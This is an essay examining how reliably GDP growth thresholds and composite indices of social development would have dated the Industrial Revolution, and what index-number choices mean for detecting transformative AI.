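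A baseline close to zero also makes false alarms likely. A rise in output per head from 100 to 150 over one century, well within DeLong's range for the time before 1800, is growth of 0.4% a year and would have passed the first test in the table. Recovery from a plague or a war could produce such a rise. If output per head fell during the baseline period, the threshold of ten times its growth rate would be negative, and even a stagnant economy would pass.

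Today's baseline growth rate is about 3%, so these problems are less serious for AI, but the higher baseline also weakens the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Going from 0.1% to 1% growth and going from 3% to 30% are both tenfold increases, but the first adds only 0.9 percentage points, while the second adds 27. We can't tell from history whether the ratio or the difference is the right way to compare them.

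### What a statistician could have known

All these tests use figures that historians compiled in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. A statistician in 1830 had much less data. *What Was the UK GDP Then?*, a survey of the available estimates, finds no continuous series for the years before 1830. Individual writers had estimated national income for single years, starting with William Petty in 1665, but they used different methods and did not correct for inflation.

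The table compares four of these early estimates for Great Britain, as Deane later adjusted them, with Broadberry and van Leeuwen's figures for about the same years. All figures are in current prices.

| Year | Estimate from the time | Modern estimate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | £228 million (Beeke and Bell) | £348 million |
| 1811–1812 | £330 million (Colquhoun) | £392 million |
| 1821–1822 | £288 million (Lowe) | £348 million |
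| 1831 | £424 million (Pebrer) | £382 million |

The early estimates imply that national income rose by 45%, fell by 13% and then rose by 47%. The last rise equals 4.4% a year for nine years, which would have looked like a dramatic acceleration. In the modern series, income in current prices rose by only 10% in that decade. The early figures would have triggered a growth threshold in 1831, but mostly because Lowe and Pebrer measured different things in different ways.

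Growth estimates would have had to correct for prices, because Britain had high inflation during the wars with France and falling prices after 1815. The data needed for better estimates were also missing. Harley notes that the census did not record occupations reasonably well until 1841. Historians have used income tax records to estimate income from property, but the tax lapsed after 1815 and did not return until 1842, so the government was collecting less of the relevant information in 1830 than in 1810.

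A statistician in 1800 would have had even more trouble detecting the Industrial Revolution. Britain held its first census in 1801, and before then writers disagreed about whether the population was growing. An observer would have found better evidence of an extraordinary change in a Lancashire cotton mill than in estimates of national income.

### The agricultural revolution

The definition of transformative AI also mentions the agricultural revolution, which an output threshold would be even worse at detecting. Farming let the same land feed many more people, but they may have been no richer than hunter-gatherers. If the population grew as fast as the food supply, output per head did not rise.

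Total output rose extremely slowly. Common estimates, which are little better than guesses, put world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC and 14 million in 3000 BC. That is growth of about 0.02% a year, or one doubling in almost 4,000 years. Christiano's test would require output to double in four years. A threshold set as a multiple of earlier growth might work in principle, since hunter-gatherer populations presumably grew even more slowly, but an observer would have needed to average over thousands of years to notice the difference.

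### Would a faster transition be easier to detect?

Defenders of growth thresholds can reply that transformative AI might be as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The same increase in output over fewer years would mean higher annual growth. In that case, the test on past revolutions would show only that a threshold designed for fast transformations misses slow ones.

A growth threshold would detect a transition that was fast enough. British output grew 2.4% a year in 1830–1870. If that growth had happened a hundred times faster, output would have multiplied by 1.024^100, or almost eleven, each year, and every threshold would have been met at once.

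At ten times the speed, the result is less clear. Growth of 2.4% a year becomes 1.024^10 − 1, or about 27%. That is enough for a four-year doubling but still short of Davidson's 30%. For the classic Industrial Revolution, the historians' dispute suddenly matters. At ten times the speed, the three estimates for the years after 1801 become:

- 30.5% a year with the figures based on Deane and Cole, which passes Davidson's threshold.
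- 20.7% with those of Crafts and Harley, which is enough for a four-year doubling but not for Davidson's threshold.
- 18.2% with the newest series, which narrowly misses a four-year doubling and falls well short of Davidson's threshold.

A disagreement of one percentage point could matter even for a threshold of 30%, because a weighting error grows with the gap in growth rates between fast and slow industries. If cotton pulls ahead of the other industries ten times as fast, giving it twice its proper weight produces an error in measured growth about ten times as large. Modern statistical offices measure far more of the economy than Hoffmann could, so their errors should be smaller, but a fast transition would magnify them.

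A faster Industrial Revolution would not have changed the order of events. In the newest series, British output first doubled within forty years in about 1835, when spinning machines, the steam engine and the factory were already decades old. If everything had happened ten times faster, the period from 1760 to 1830 would have lasted seven years, and the first four-year doubling would have finished about six months after that period ended.

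## How are composite indices of social development built, and do they date transitions better?

Output growth would have been a late and ambiguous sign of the Industrial Revolution. But industrialisation eventually also changed how long people lived, how they fought and who governed them, so an index that covers several of these changes might detect a transition better. To build one, a researcher chooses indicators, fills gaps in the data, puts the indicators on a common scale, weights them and combines them. Each of these choices can change the date at which the index seems to take off.

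### Choosing the indicators

The index with the longest span comes from Ian Morris's *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), which covers about 15,000 years. Morris, a historian, wanted to measure "social development", by which he means a community's ability to get things done in the world. He scores four traits:

- energy capture, which is the food, fuel and raw materials that each person uses;
- organisation, for which he uses the size of the largest city;
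- information technology;
- war-making capacity.

Morris adapted the approach of the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. But the HDI has a different purpose: it combines income, health and education to show what people are able to do and be. A third index, from the historian Auke Rijpma's *A composite view on inequality and well-being*, appears in an OECD volume on living standards. It combines ten indicators for countries since 1820: GDP per head, real wages, height, life expectancy, education, democracy, biodiversity, homicide, working hours and extreme poverty.

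These indices could move in opposite directions during the same event. If AI gave a government overwhelming military power and the government then abolished elections, Morris's index would rise, while the democracy indicator in Rijpma's would fall. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI covers harmful changes as well as good ones, so an index of well-being might stay flat or even drop during a transformation.

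The HDI uses national averages, so it doesn't reflect inequality within countries. Adjusting for that inequality lowers the world's HDI by 22%, according to *Human Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Hsu, Tapia and colleagues, 2026).

### Filling the gaps

Historical data are patchy, and McCants (2025) warns in *The pursuit of well-being* that the evidence people want about past well-being may not exist. Rijpma fills gaps by interpolation, estimating missing values from the known values around them. If an indicator stood at 100 in 1820 and 121 in 1840, his method gives 110 for 1830, but it misses any slump or boom between the two dates. He reports a regional average only if real data cover at least 40% of the region's population.

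Researchers also fill gaps in one indicator with data from another. Many of the nineteenth-century poverty figures in Rijpma's index are guesses based on GDP per head and income inequality. When GDP and poverty improve together in those years, it is partly because the poverty figures were derived from GDP. Deane and Cole's index had the same weakness, since they used population to estimate farm output.

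### Putting everything on one scale

Researchers can't add years of life to dollars of income, so they first convert both to a common scale. For each trait, Morris gives the highest level reached by 2000 a score of 250 points and scores everything else in proportion. The United States used about 230,000 kilocalories of energy per person per day in 2000, so the West scores 250 points. Japan used about 104,000, so the East scores 113.

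The HDI uses fixed lower and upper limits called goalposts. For life expectancy they are 20 and 85 years. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) works through the example of Benin, where life expectancy was 60.8 years in 2023:

(60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.628

UNDP first takes the logarithm of income, because an extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage changes count equally, so a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as a rise from $10,000 to $20,000.

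The date of a transition depends heavily on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. The table applies both scales to DeLong's estimates of world output per head, with the 1800 level set to 0% of the change and the 2000 level to 100%.

| Year | Output per head | Change complete, linear scale | Change complete, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | $200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1850 | $300 | 2% | 12% |
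| 1900 | $679 | 8% | 35% |
| 2000 | $6,539 | 100% | 100% |

For 1900, the linear figure is (679 − 200) / (6,539 − 200), or about 8%. The logarithmic figure is ln(679/200) / ln(6,539/200), or about 35%. If growth was steady during the twentieth century, the change was half complete in about 1923 on the logarithmic scale and about 1971 on the linear one, so the choice of scale alone moves the midpoint by almost half a century.

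Both calculations also depend on knowing where the change ends. Suppose output per head later rises tenfold, to $65,390. The change that looked complete in 2000 would have been only 10% complete on the linear scale and 60% complete on the logarithmic one. Someone watching for transformative AI would have to guess the end point, which a historian can choose afterwards.

UNDP caps the income that counts towards a country's Human Development Index (HDI) at $75,000 per person, a level nine countries had already passed in 2023. Norway is one of them, so if AI multiplied Norwegian incomes by ten, the country's HDI would stay the same unless people also lived longer or got more schooling. In poorer countries, the HDI would rise only slightly. If income per person in Benin grew by 30% in one year and nothing else changed, its HDI would go from 0.515 to 0.527. The HDI is therefore close to useless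 for detecting explosive growth, though UNDP never designed it for that purpose.

### Weighting and combining

Most indices give their main parts equal weight, but equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Morris gives each trait a maximum of 250 points. Because modern weapons are so destructive, no army before 1600 earns even 0.2 points for war-making. A society that captured no energy except 2,000 kilocalories of food per person per day would earn about 2 points for energy, ten times as much. Morris's index is therefore largely a measure of energy use for most of history. In a review of the book, the economic historian Eric Jones observes that energy capture has the largest influence on the combined result.

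Rijpma derives his weights from the data with a latent variable model, which assumes that all the indicators partly reflect one hidden quantity, here well-being. Indicators that are closely correlated with the others get more weight. Life expectancy gets 0.99, education 0.95, GDP per head 0.74 and homicide −0.13. Biodiversity gets −0.35, which has the wrong sign because countries lost species as they became richer and healthier. The index therefore counts a loss of biodiversity as a gain in well-being.

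Taking weights from past correlations is a serious weakness in an index meant to detect a new kind of change. Wages and GDP have usually risen together. If AI made GDP soar while wages collapsed, the old weights would be a poor guide to how much each mattered.

The last step is to combine the parts. Until 2010, UNDP took the ordinary average of the HDI's three scores. It then switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of their product. Benin scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which gives an HDI of 0.515, compared with an ordinary average of 0.525. The difference grows when the scores are more uneven. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of only 0.43.

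Rodríguez (2010), who was head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. The old formula let a gain in income make up for an equal loss in health no matter how bad health already was, while the new one gives more weight to improvements in the areas where a country is weakest. To critics who complained that the change made Africa look worse, Rodríguez replied that Africa's average had only fallen from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average.

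### Do the weights need a theory?

Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's research director, criticizes such indices in *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011). He uses "mashup index" for a composite whose makers can choose the parts and weights almost freely, because neither theory nor established practice guides them. GDP is also a composite, but its weights are market prices, and economists have a theory of when prices are suitable weights. They have no such theory for deciding how many years of schooling equal a year of life.

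Every composite still implies trade-offs between its components, and Ravallion calculated some of them. In the 2010 HDI, an extra year of life expectancy counted the same as an extra $0.50 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe, and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. The index multiplies the scores for health, income and schooling, so a longer life adds very little in a country where income is very low. Zimbabwe had the lowest HDI, and to catch up with the second-lowest country through health alone, it would have needed a life expectancy of more than 150 years. In VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion attributes the sharp fall in the value the index places on life in poor countries to the switch to the geometric mean.

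He found similar problems in the Multidimensional Poverty Index, which combines ten measures of household deprivation. It gives the death of a child the same weight as having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning no radio, television, telephone, bike or car combined. Oxfam's *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index* includes his plainer version of the objection, that the index adds apples and oranges whose relative price is unknown.

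Rodríguez answered that critics were misreading the HDI. He argued that it is an index of capabilities and that societies may value other things too, so its trade-offs don't put a price on life. They only reflect how little extra income adds to people's capabilities in rich countries. Ravallion responded in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that this was inconsistent, because UNDP had dropped the old formula for having the wrong trade-offs and could hardly say that trade-offs were irrelevant to the new one.

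Ravallion's argument is stronger, at least for using an index to date a transition. If health improves while incomes fall, the trade-off between them determines whether the index rises or falls, even if no one calls that trade-off a value.

Rijpma defends composites more modestly. He accepts Ravallion's point that the weights are judgements about what matters, but argues that readers faced with many indicators will summarise them anyway, by focusing on some and forgetting others. A composite summarises them openly and consistently. This is a good reason to publish a composite in a history book, but a weaker reason to attach consequences to one.

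A partial remedy is to test whether a result holds under other reasonable weights. In *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2018) propose agreeing on a minimum and maximum weight for each part of an index, and they check whether countries' HDI improved over time under different weights within those limits. A test for transformative AI could likewise count a change only if it appears under every set of weights within the agreed limits. People would still have to agree on the limits, but that should be easier than agreeing on exact weights.

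### Six measures that bend together

Another option is to leave the indicators separate, as Muehlhauser did in his 2017 study of how much the Industrial Revolution changed human well-being. He listed the aspects of well-being that seemed most fundamental to him, looked for data going back to 1000 BCE, and plotted the six resulting measures side by side.

| Measure | Area covered | Basis of the curve before 1800 |
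|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | World | Assumed slow rise between 25 and 30 years |
| GDP per head | World | DeLong's estimates |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | World | Assumed slow change; data begin in 1820 |
| Energy capture per person | Leading regions of East and West | Morris's estimates |
| War-making capacity | Leading regions of East and West | Morris's estimates |
| Share of people living in a democracy | World | Set to zero; data begin in 1800 |

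Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, though it is an odd measure of well-being. A society that can fly bombs around the world in hours can also fly passengers and goods. Historians also have unusually good evidence about war, because rulers liked to record their battles and men were often buried with their weapons.

He found no usable long-run data on happiness or on social life, such as trust and friendship. He also tried to estimate the share of people who were not slaves, which he thought might be the best measure of political freedom. His view of the likely curve changed several times. Slavery had declined in northern Europe long before industrialization, but it flourished in the Islamic world over the same period, and many serfs were hardly freer than slaves. He collected estimates in a spreadsheet but never finished it. The six curves therefore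 cover only what he could find data for, and omit some of what he considered most important.

All six curves bend sharply upwards shortly after 1800 (the poverty curve shows the share of people who escaped poverty). Before then, world life expectancy may have varied by about five years. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. The jump remains visible on a logarithmic scale, so it isn't just a result of how the charts are drawn.

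The agreement between the curves is weaker evidence about timing than it looks. Muehlhauser had no continuous data for life expectancy, poverty or democracy before about 1800, so he drew those parts of the curves from historians' general impressions. Those impressions are probably right that most people were poor, died young and had no vote. But if a series begins in 1800 or 1820 and the line before it is assumed, the curve can hardly bend before the data begin. Energy use and GDP also overlap, so they are not fully independent evidence. Muehlhauser suspects that the energy curve would bend less sharply if the figures covered the whole world.

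If the six curves do turn upwards at the same time, any weighted average of them will too, so the choice of weights hardly affects the date. But the average then adds little, because any one of the curves would have given about the same date. Ravallion notes more generally that if indicators are perfectly correlated, the weights make no difference and adding the indicators up gains nothing. A composite is most useful when its components diverge, but that is also when its result depends most on the weights.

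### Four measures that pull apart

The components did diverge in England, where industrialisation began. In *Optimism or pessimism?*, Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong (2021) combined income, health, working time and inequality for English workers between 1760 and 1850. The table gives their results, with details from Gallardo Albarrán's *Industrialization, health and human welfare* (2022).

| Measure | 1760–1800 | 1800–1850 |
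|---|---|---|
| Real wages | Fell by almost 0.3% a year | Rose |
| Life expectancy at birth | Rose by 5 years | Stagnated |
| Working time | Rose steeply | Stopped rising, at a high level |
| Income inequality | Rose rapidly | Stayed high |
| Combined welfare | Fell by about 0.3% a year | Rose by almost 0.7% a year |

Annual working time rose from roughly 2,500 to 3,200 hours over the whole period. Combined welfare was only 22% higher in 1850 than in 1760, an average rise of about 0.2% a year. This gain was about a fifth smaller than the gain in GDP per head.

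This composite comes closer to meeting Ravallion's objection than the HDI does, because its weights are based on a theory. Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong use a method from the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, which estimates how much utility, or satisfaction, an average person could expect from a given combination of income, lifespan, leisure and equality. Applying the theory still requires numbers for how strongly people value an hour of leisure or dislike the risk of being poor, and there are no surveys of English mill workers to supply them.

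Whether workers' lives appear to have improved before 1800 depends on the indicators chosen. An index of only wages and health shows improvement, because longer lifespans more than made up for lower pay. Adding working time and inequality turns the improvement into a decline. The HDI includes neither of these and shows clear improvement throughout.

An earlier version of the research was more positive. *A composite perspective on British living standards during the Industrial Revolution* (Gallardo Albarrán, 2016) covered 1781 to 1851 and found that health raised welfare until the 1810s and wages raised it afterwards. That implies gains well before 1800, whereas the 2021 article dates the start of improvement to about 1800. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because they cover different periods.

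After that date the composite rose faster than output. AIER, an American free-market think tank, reports from the 2021 article that welfare grew by 39% between 1800 and 1850, compared with 32% for GDP per head. It takes this as evidence that industrialisation was good for the poor even in its early decades. But Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong think workers' lives did not change substantially until after 1850, when the working classes began to benefit from higher productivity and governments began to improve public health. They also suspect that including pollution, education and the social costs of factories would strengthen this conclusion.

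### Which dates do composites give?

Rijpma's index covers Britain over a longer period. He scores each indicator by how far it is from its average across all countries and years, so 0 is roughly average and negative scores are below average.

| Period | Britain's score | Average rise per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | −0.27 to 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.09 to 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 1910–1950 | 0.75 to 1.47 | 0.18 |
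| 1950–1970 | 1.47 to 2.02 | 0.28 |
| 1970–2000 | 2.02 to 2.87 | 0.28 |

Only about 11% of the index's rise between 1820 and 2000 had taken place by 1870. The index rose fastest after 1950, just as British GDP did, so anyone who used it to date the Industrial Revolution would place it in the second half of the twentieth century. The series also begins in 1820, so it has no pre-industrial baseline against which to show a break.

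Small differences in the scores mean little, especially for the early years. Rijpma's index puts Nigeria in 2000 (0.27) below the United States in 1820 (0.31), although he writes that no country in 2000 did worse than the United States in 1820. The 1820 score is uncertain enough that the order could easily be the reverse.

Composites of well-being therefore tend to date the transition later than the inventions that started it, and often later than output does. This makes sense, since new machines have to spread before they raise incomes, and higher incomes take time to pay for sewers and schools. Muehlhauser gives a similar explanation for why most of his curves bend only decades after British industrialisation began. An index of technological power, like Morris's, could in principle show the transition sooner. But his scores rest on rough estimates, with a wide margin of error for war-making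 even in 1900, so they are better suited to comparing centuries than decades.

Governments have not settled on a composite either. In May 2026, a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General published *Counting What Counts*, which proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators of progress, each read separately, to complement GDP. According to the UN's page on the project (2026), views are still divided on whether to add no headline number, a few, or a single composite index.

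Ravallion also prefers dashboards, because they don't hide trade-offs inside a formula. To date a transition with a dashboard, however, we need a rule for how many indicators must change, and by how much. If the rule is that transformative AI arrives when any four of Muehlhauser's six curves bend upwards, then every curve has the same weight, including life expectancy and the ability to wage war.

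## How much does measured growth depend on the weights?

Unlike a composite index, real GDP weights goods and services by what people spend on them, so the weights change whenever prices or spending habits do. Two statisticians with the same perfect records of every sale could report growth rates that differ by a factor of ten if they used different weights.

### Growth as a weighted average

To measure real growth, statisticians find out how much the quantity of each good has grown and take an average, weighting each good by its share of spending:

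g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

Here g₁ is the growth in the quantity of good 1, and σ₁ is the share of all spending that goes to it. If people spend 20% of their money on housing and the amount of housing rises by 1%, housing adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. If they spend 0.01% on a new gadget and output of the gadget doubles, it adds 0.01 points.

The formula gives one answer for small changes, but when a price falls by 90% in a year, statisticians have to decide whether to value the extra units at the old price, the new price or something in between.

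### One year, four growth rates

Suppose people spend $98 on ordinary goods and $2 on AI services, which buys two units at $1 each. A year later the price of a unit is 10 cents and people buy 20 units, so they still spend $2. Nothing else changes. Statisticians could use any of four indices to calculate growth:

- A Laspeyres index values both years' quantities at the first year's prices (p₀): Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀.
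- A Paasche index values both years' quantities at the second year's prices (p₁): Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀.
- A Fisher index is the geometric mean of those two, the square root of their product.
- A continuously chained index divides the year into tiny steps, applies the weighted-average formula to each step with up-to-date shares, and multiplies the results together.

| Index | Calculation | Measured growth |
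|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | (98 + 20) / (98 + 2) = 1.18 | 18% |
| Fisher | √(1.18 × 1.018) = 1.096 | 9.6% |
| Continuous chaining | 10^0.02 = 1.047 | 4.7% |
| Paasche | (98 + 2) / (98 + 0.2) = 1.018 | 1.8% |

The continuous figure is based on the assumption that the price falls as quantity rises, by just enough to keep AI services at 2% of spending throughout. Each 1% rise in their quantity then adds 0.02% to output, and a tenfold rise multiplies output by 10^0.02.

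Growth of 18% a year is close to the 18.9% average that Christiano's four-year doubling requires. Growth of 9.6% is about three times the world's present rate, while 4.7% would be a very good year and 1.8% a disappointing one. None of these figures reaches Davidson's 30%. The next table shows what share of spending would have to go to AI services for the same tenfold rise in quantity and 90% fall in price to produce 30% growth.

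| Index | Share of spending needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 3.3% |
| Fisher | 6.6% |
| Continuous chaining | 11.4% |
| Paasche | 25.6% |

A law that specified "30% real growth" without naming an index would therefore leave open whether the AI sector had to make up a thirtieth or a quarter of the economy.

Measured growth depends on how often statisticians update the weights, as well as on which index they use. If AI services grow and get cheaper at a steady pace through the year, a Fisher index calculated once for the whole year gives growth of 9.6%. Four quarterly Fisher indices multiplied together give 5.0%, and twelve monthly ones give 4.7%.

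Continuous chaining removes this problem but introduces what economists call path-dependence. Measured growth depends on the route the economy takes as well as on where it starts and ends. Suppose an AI company is short of computing power in January and rations access at $1 a unit. It expands supply tenfold by November, still at $1, and cuts the price in December. Continuous chaining measures growth of 18%, because all the expansion happened at the old price. If the company instead cuts the price in January and customers take the rest of the year to respond, the same index measures growth of 1.8%, even though the economy starts and ends the year in the same state in both cases.

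### American growth in 1998

Statistical offices used to value every year's output at the prices of a single base year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, did this until 1996. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (2000), Karl Whelan of the Federal Reserve calculated what measured American growth in 1998 would have been with different base years.

| Prices used | US growth in 1998 |
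|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Measured at 1970 prices, US growth passed a 30% threshold in 1998, when the economy grew by more than a third. People living there would not have said it grew that much, and the chained figures put growth at 3.8% a year over 1996–98. The high number comes mostly from computers. Computing power was so expensive in 1970 that, at that year's prices, an ordinary year's output of desktop computers has an enormous value.

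The Bureau used to limit the distortion by moving the base year forward every five years. Each move lowered the growth rates already published for recent years, and Whelan estimates that the revision for the late 1990s would have exceeded two percentage points. Growth in 1998 would have met a contract's 5% trigger if measured at 1990 prices, but not at 1995 prices.

Since 1996 the Bureau has calculated a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring periods and chained the results. Growth in 1998 now depends only on prices in 1997 and 1998, whatever the base year, but the real components no longer add up to the real total. Dividing real high-tech investment by total real equipment investment seems to show that high-tech goods make up more than half of the total, but Whelan warns that this ratio is meaningless. Any future claim that AI accounts for some percentage of "real GDP" would be meaningless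 for the same reason. A law that relied on AI's share of the economy would have to use its share of spending at current prices, because those components do add up.

### The Gerschenkron effect

Computers are an extreme case of a pattern that economists noticed much earlier in machinery. While preparing a study of the Soviet Union, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron calculated how much American machinery output grew between 1899 and 1939. *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* (Dikhanov, 1999) reports his results: output rose more than fifteenfold (7.1% a year) at 1899 prices but only doubled (1.7% a year) at 1939 prices.

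The Gerschenkron effect is the tendency of growth to look faster at early prices than at late ones. It arises because the goods that get cheaper are usually the ones whose output grows most, and early prices give those goods more weight than late prices do. The gap widened after the Second World War. According to Dikhanov, real American spending on business equipment grew by 26.1% a year between 1959 and 1987 at 1959 prices, but by 4.7% a year at 1987 prices. Over those 28 years, that amounts to about a 660-fold increase at 1959 prices and less than a fourfold increase at 1987 prices.

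Soviet industrialisation shows the effect on a whole economy. Under the first five-year plans, a mostly rural country built a machine industry in about a decade. *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (Harrison, 2000) collects the rival estimates of industrial growth. The table gives growth between 1927/28 and 1937, with annual rates calculated over nine years.

| Series | Prices used | Output in 1937 (1927/28 = 1) | Annual growth |
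|---|---|---|---|
| National income, official | 1926/27 | 3.86 | 16.2% |
| National income, Bergson | 1928 | 2.75 | 11.9% |
| National income, Bergson | 1937 | 1.62 | 5.5% |
| Machinery, official | 1926/27 | 11.0 | 30.5% |
| Civilian machinery, Moorsteen | 1928 | 17.9 | 37.8% |
| Civilian machinery, Moorsteen | 1937 | 8.9 | 27.5% |
| Civilian machinery, Moorsteen | 1955 | 5.5 | 20.9% |
| Civilian machinery, Gerschenkron | 1939 (US) | 5.25 | 20.2% |

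Abram Bergson, an American economist, used the same output data to calculate Soviet national income at two sets of prices. At 1928 prices output doubled in about six years, and at 1937 prices it would have taken thirteen. Machines were scarce and expensive in 1928, so each extra tractor added a lot to output measured at that year's prices. By 1937 tractors and motor vehicles had fallen in price by more than half, and their share of the value of machinery output had risen from 1% to 37%.

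Both of Bergson's figures are valid. The higher one values output at 1928 prices, and the lower one at 1937 prices. Gerschenkron thought the difference too informative to hide in an average. He saw nothing meaningful in a Fisher index of his American figures, which would have shown growth of about five and a half times, a result that neither set of prices gives.

The pricing of new products also distorted the official Soviet figures. Planners valued output at the "unchanged prices" of 1926/27 and rewarded factories for meeting targets in those prices. A new product had no 1926/27 price, so it usually entered the plan at the cost of its first small production run, measured in current, inflated prices. Once mass production had made the product cheap, the factory could keep reporting it at the old high price. Harrison attributes the exaggeration of growth mainly to this method and to the factories'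 interest in high prices, and notes that Western experts had rejected deliberate fabrication as an explanation. An AI company whose legal duties depended on measured growth would also have an interest in how statisticians priced its new products, though it would probably want those prices to be low.

Harrison argues against trusting whichever estimate is lowest, because Western methods often missed improvements in new products and so understated growth. For machinery in the 1930s, a Fisher index from Moorsteen's data rises nearly thirteenfold. This is more than the official figures rise once Harrison corrects them for small workshops that the 1928 data left out.

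### Does GDP ignore whatever becomes cheap?

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, imagines an economy that makes three units each of apples and brass, all priced at $1 a unit. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and brass output rises to 15 units, while the output and price of apples stay the same. GDP grows by 200% at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but by 36% at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50.

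Wentworth assumed that official figures use recent prices. Goods that have become very cheap then carry almost no weight, so real GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He thinks this explains why American real GDP has grown only sixfold since 1960 while the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of perhaps a trillion. He previously took the smoothness of GDP as good evidence against a sudden AI takeoff, but now thinks it provides almost no evidence about one. After a huge jump in AI, statisticians would recalculate growth at the new prices, and houses or old master paintings would dominate the result.

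But chaining deals with part of this. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, American statisticians adopted it for this reason, and it is now the usual method in rich countries. Chained growth for 1998 keeps the weight that computers had in 1998, however cheap they became later. A jump in AI would therefore show up if people were spending a lot on AI at the time. With continuous chaining, a tenfold rise in AI services adds 4.7% to output if they take 2% of spending throughout, and 58% if they take 20%. Wentworth concedes that rapid growth in one sector can raise chained GDP for a few years, until prices have dropped far enough, but he still thinks his conclusion roughly holds over long periods.

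Another commenter defended the weights, arguing that if a good stays valuable as it becomes plentiful, buyers keep paying for it, its price falls slowly and it keeps its weight. If its price collapses, an extra unit is worth little to anyone, and GDP rightly excludes it. Wentworth accepted most of the mathematics but replied that he was interested in forecasting AI, not in measuring how much consumers benefit. His reply has some merit, since a technology can upset the balance of military power while its price falls towards zero.

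He suggested valuing the future at today's prices to see how strange it will look to us, just as valuing the present at 1960 prices shows how strange it would look to someone from 1960. In a follow-up, *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (2024), he noted that GDP measured at 1984 prices has grown by several orders of magnitude since then, with nearly all of the growth coming from electronics.

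Philip Trammell's *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) rejects fixed base-year weights with a thought experiment. If somebody turned the oceans into orange juice, the juice would be worth about ten million times the world's annual output at a fixed price of $1 a litre, and every growth threshold in use would be met many times over. The actual benefit would be free orange juice for people at the beach. At a fixed price, the billionth glass counts as much as the first, so the measure overstates growth when a new technology makes something suddenly abundant, which is the case that matters here.

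### When richer people want different things

Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, doesn't think chaining is safe either. He thinks statisticians could in principle fix GDP's omission of free and unpaid goods, a common complaint. His own objection would remain even if they recorded and priced everything perfectly.

The answer depends on whether people's preferences are homothetic. A person has homothetic preferences if, whenever she prefers one basket of goods to another, she would also prefer ten times the first to ten times the second. At given prices, she then spends the same share of her budget on each good however rich she is, so with ten times the budget she buys ten times as much of everything.

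If everyone has the same homothetic preferences, real GDP works very well. Economists can then represent those preferences by a function U that doubles whenever every quantity doubles. Shoppers adjust their purchases until relative prices match the relative value of one more unit of each good. A good's share of spending therefore equals the percentage rise in U from 1% more of that good, so average quantity growth, weighted by spending shares, equals the growth of U. Because U depends only on what people consume now, the route they took to get there can't affect the total. This result doesn't hold for the year in which customers were slow to respond to a price cut, because shoppers who adjusted at once would never take that route.

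Real preferences are not homothetic, meaning that the share of money people spend on each good changes as they get richer. A billionaire spends a far smaller share on basic food than a starving person does. As a result, real GDP depends on the path the economy takes even if shoppers adjust instantly, and its growth can slow because people have become better off.

Trammell's simplest example has two goods. An economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1% a year. The benefit from each good has an upper limit, because a person can gain only so much in one day from eating apples or hearing the same piece again. As food becomes plentiful, people value extra food less and shift their spending to quartets. GDP growth falls to 3% a year when quartets make up half of spending and to 1.4% when they make up 90%, and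 it eventually approaches 1%.

People have as much food as they would have had without the invention, plus music. Yet real GDP is lower than it would have been, and the gap widens every year. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, plot both histories and show that the world with quartets has higher utility and lower GDP.

If the quartets then disappeared, statisticians would record the loss as negative growth, so GDP would fall further. People would have only food, in the same amount as if nobody had ever invented quartets, but their real GDP would be lower than in that world.

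The same arithmetic could keep measured growth below a threshold even during an AI transformation. Suppose AI doubles the output of every existing good each year and also creates new goods whose output grows by 1% a year. If 98% of spending has moved to the new goods, measured growth is 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 3%, the same as today. Unlike the more common argument that slow tasks hold back output, this example doesn't require any task that AI can't do.

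Trammell accepts that people in countries with a high GDP live better, and that people today live better than their ancestors did with less, but says this doesn't settle whether GDP and prosperity go together across the possible futures that a forecast about AI compares. He imagines a world where the first good grows by 5% a year, the second by 2.5%, the third by 1.67% and so on, so that with n goods long-run growth is 5/n per cent. In this world, richer countries have more of everything at any moment, and GDP and prosperity rise together over time. But across futures that differ in how many goods people invent, each extra good makes people better off and lowers GDP. Economists have checked the correlation between countries and between dates, but nobody has data to check it between possible futures.

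The argument depends on new goods growing more slowly than old ones, which is an empirical question and the argument's weakest point. Semiconductors are newer than musical performances but have grown much faster. Trammell gives two reasons why more variety might still lower growth: researchers have to divide their time among more goods, and producers who learn by doing have had less practice with new ones. Neither reason guarantees the result. If new goods grew unusually fast, they would raise measured growth, and a threshold based on it would be crossed early.

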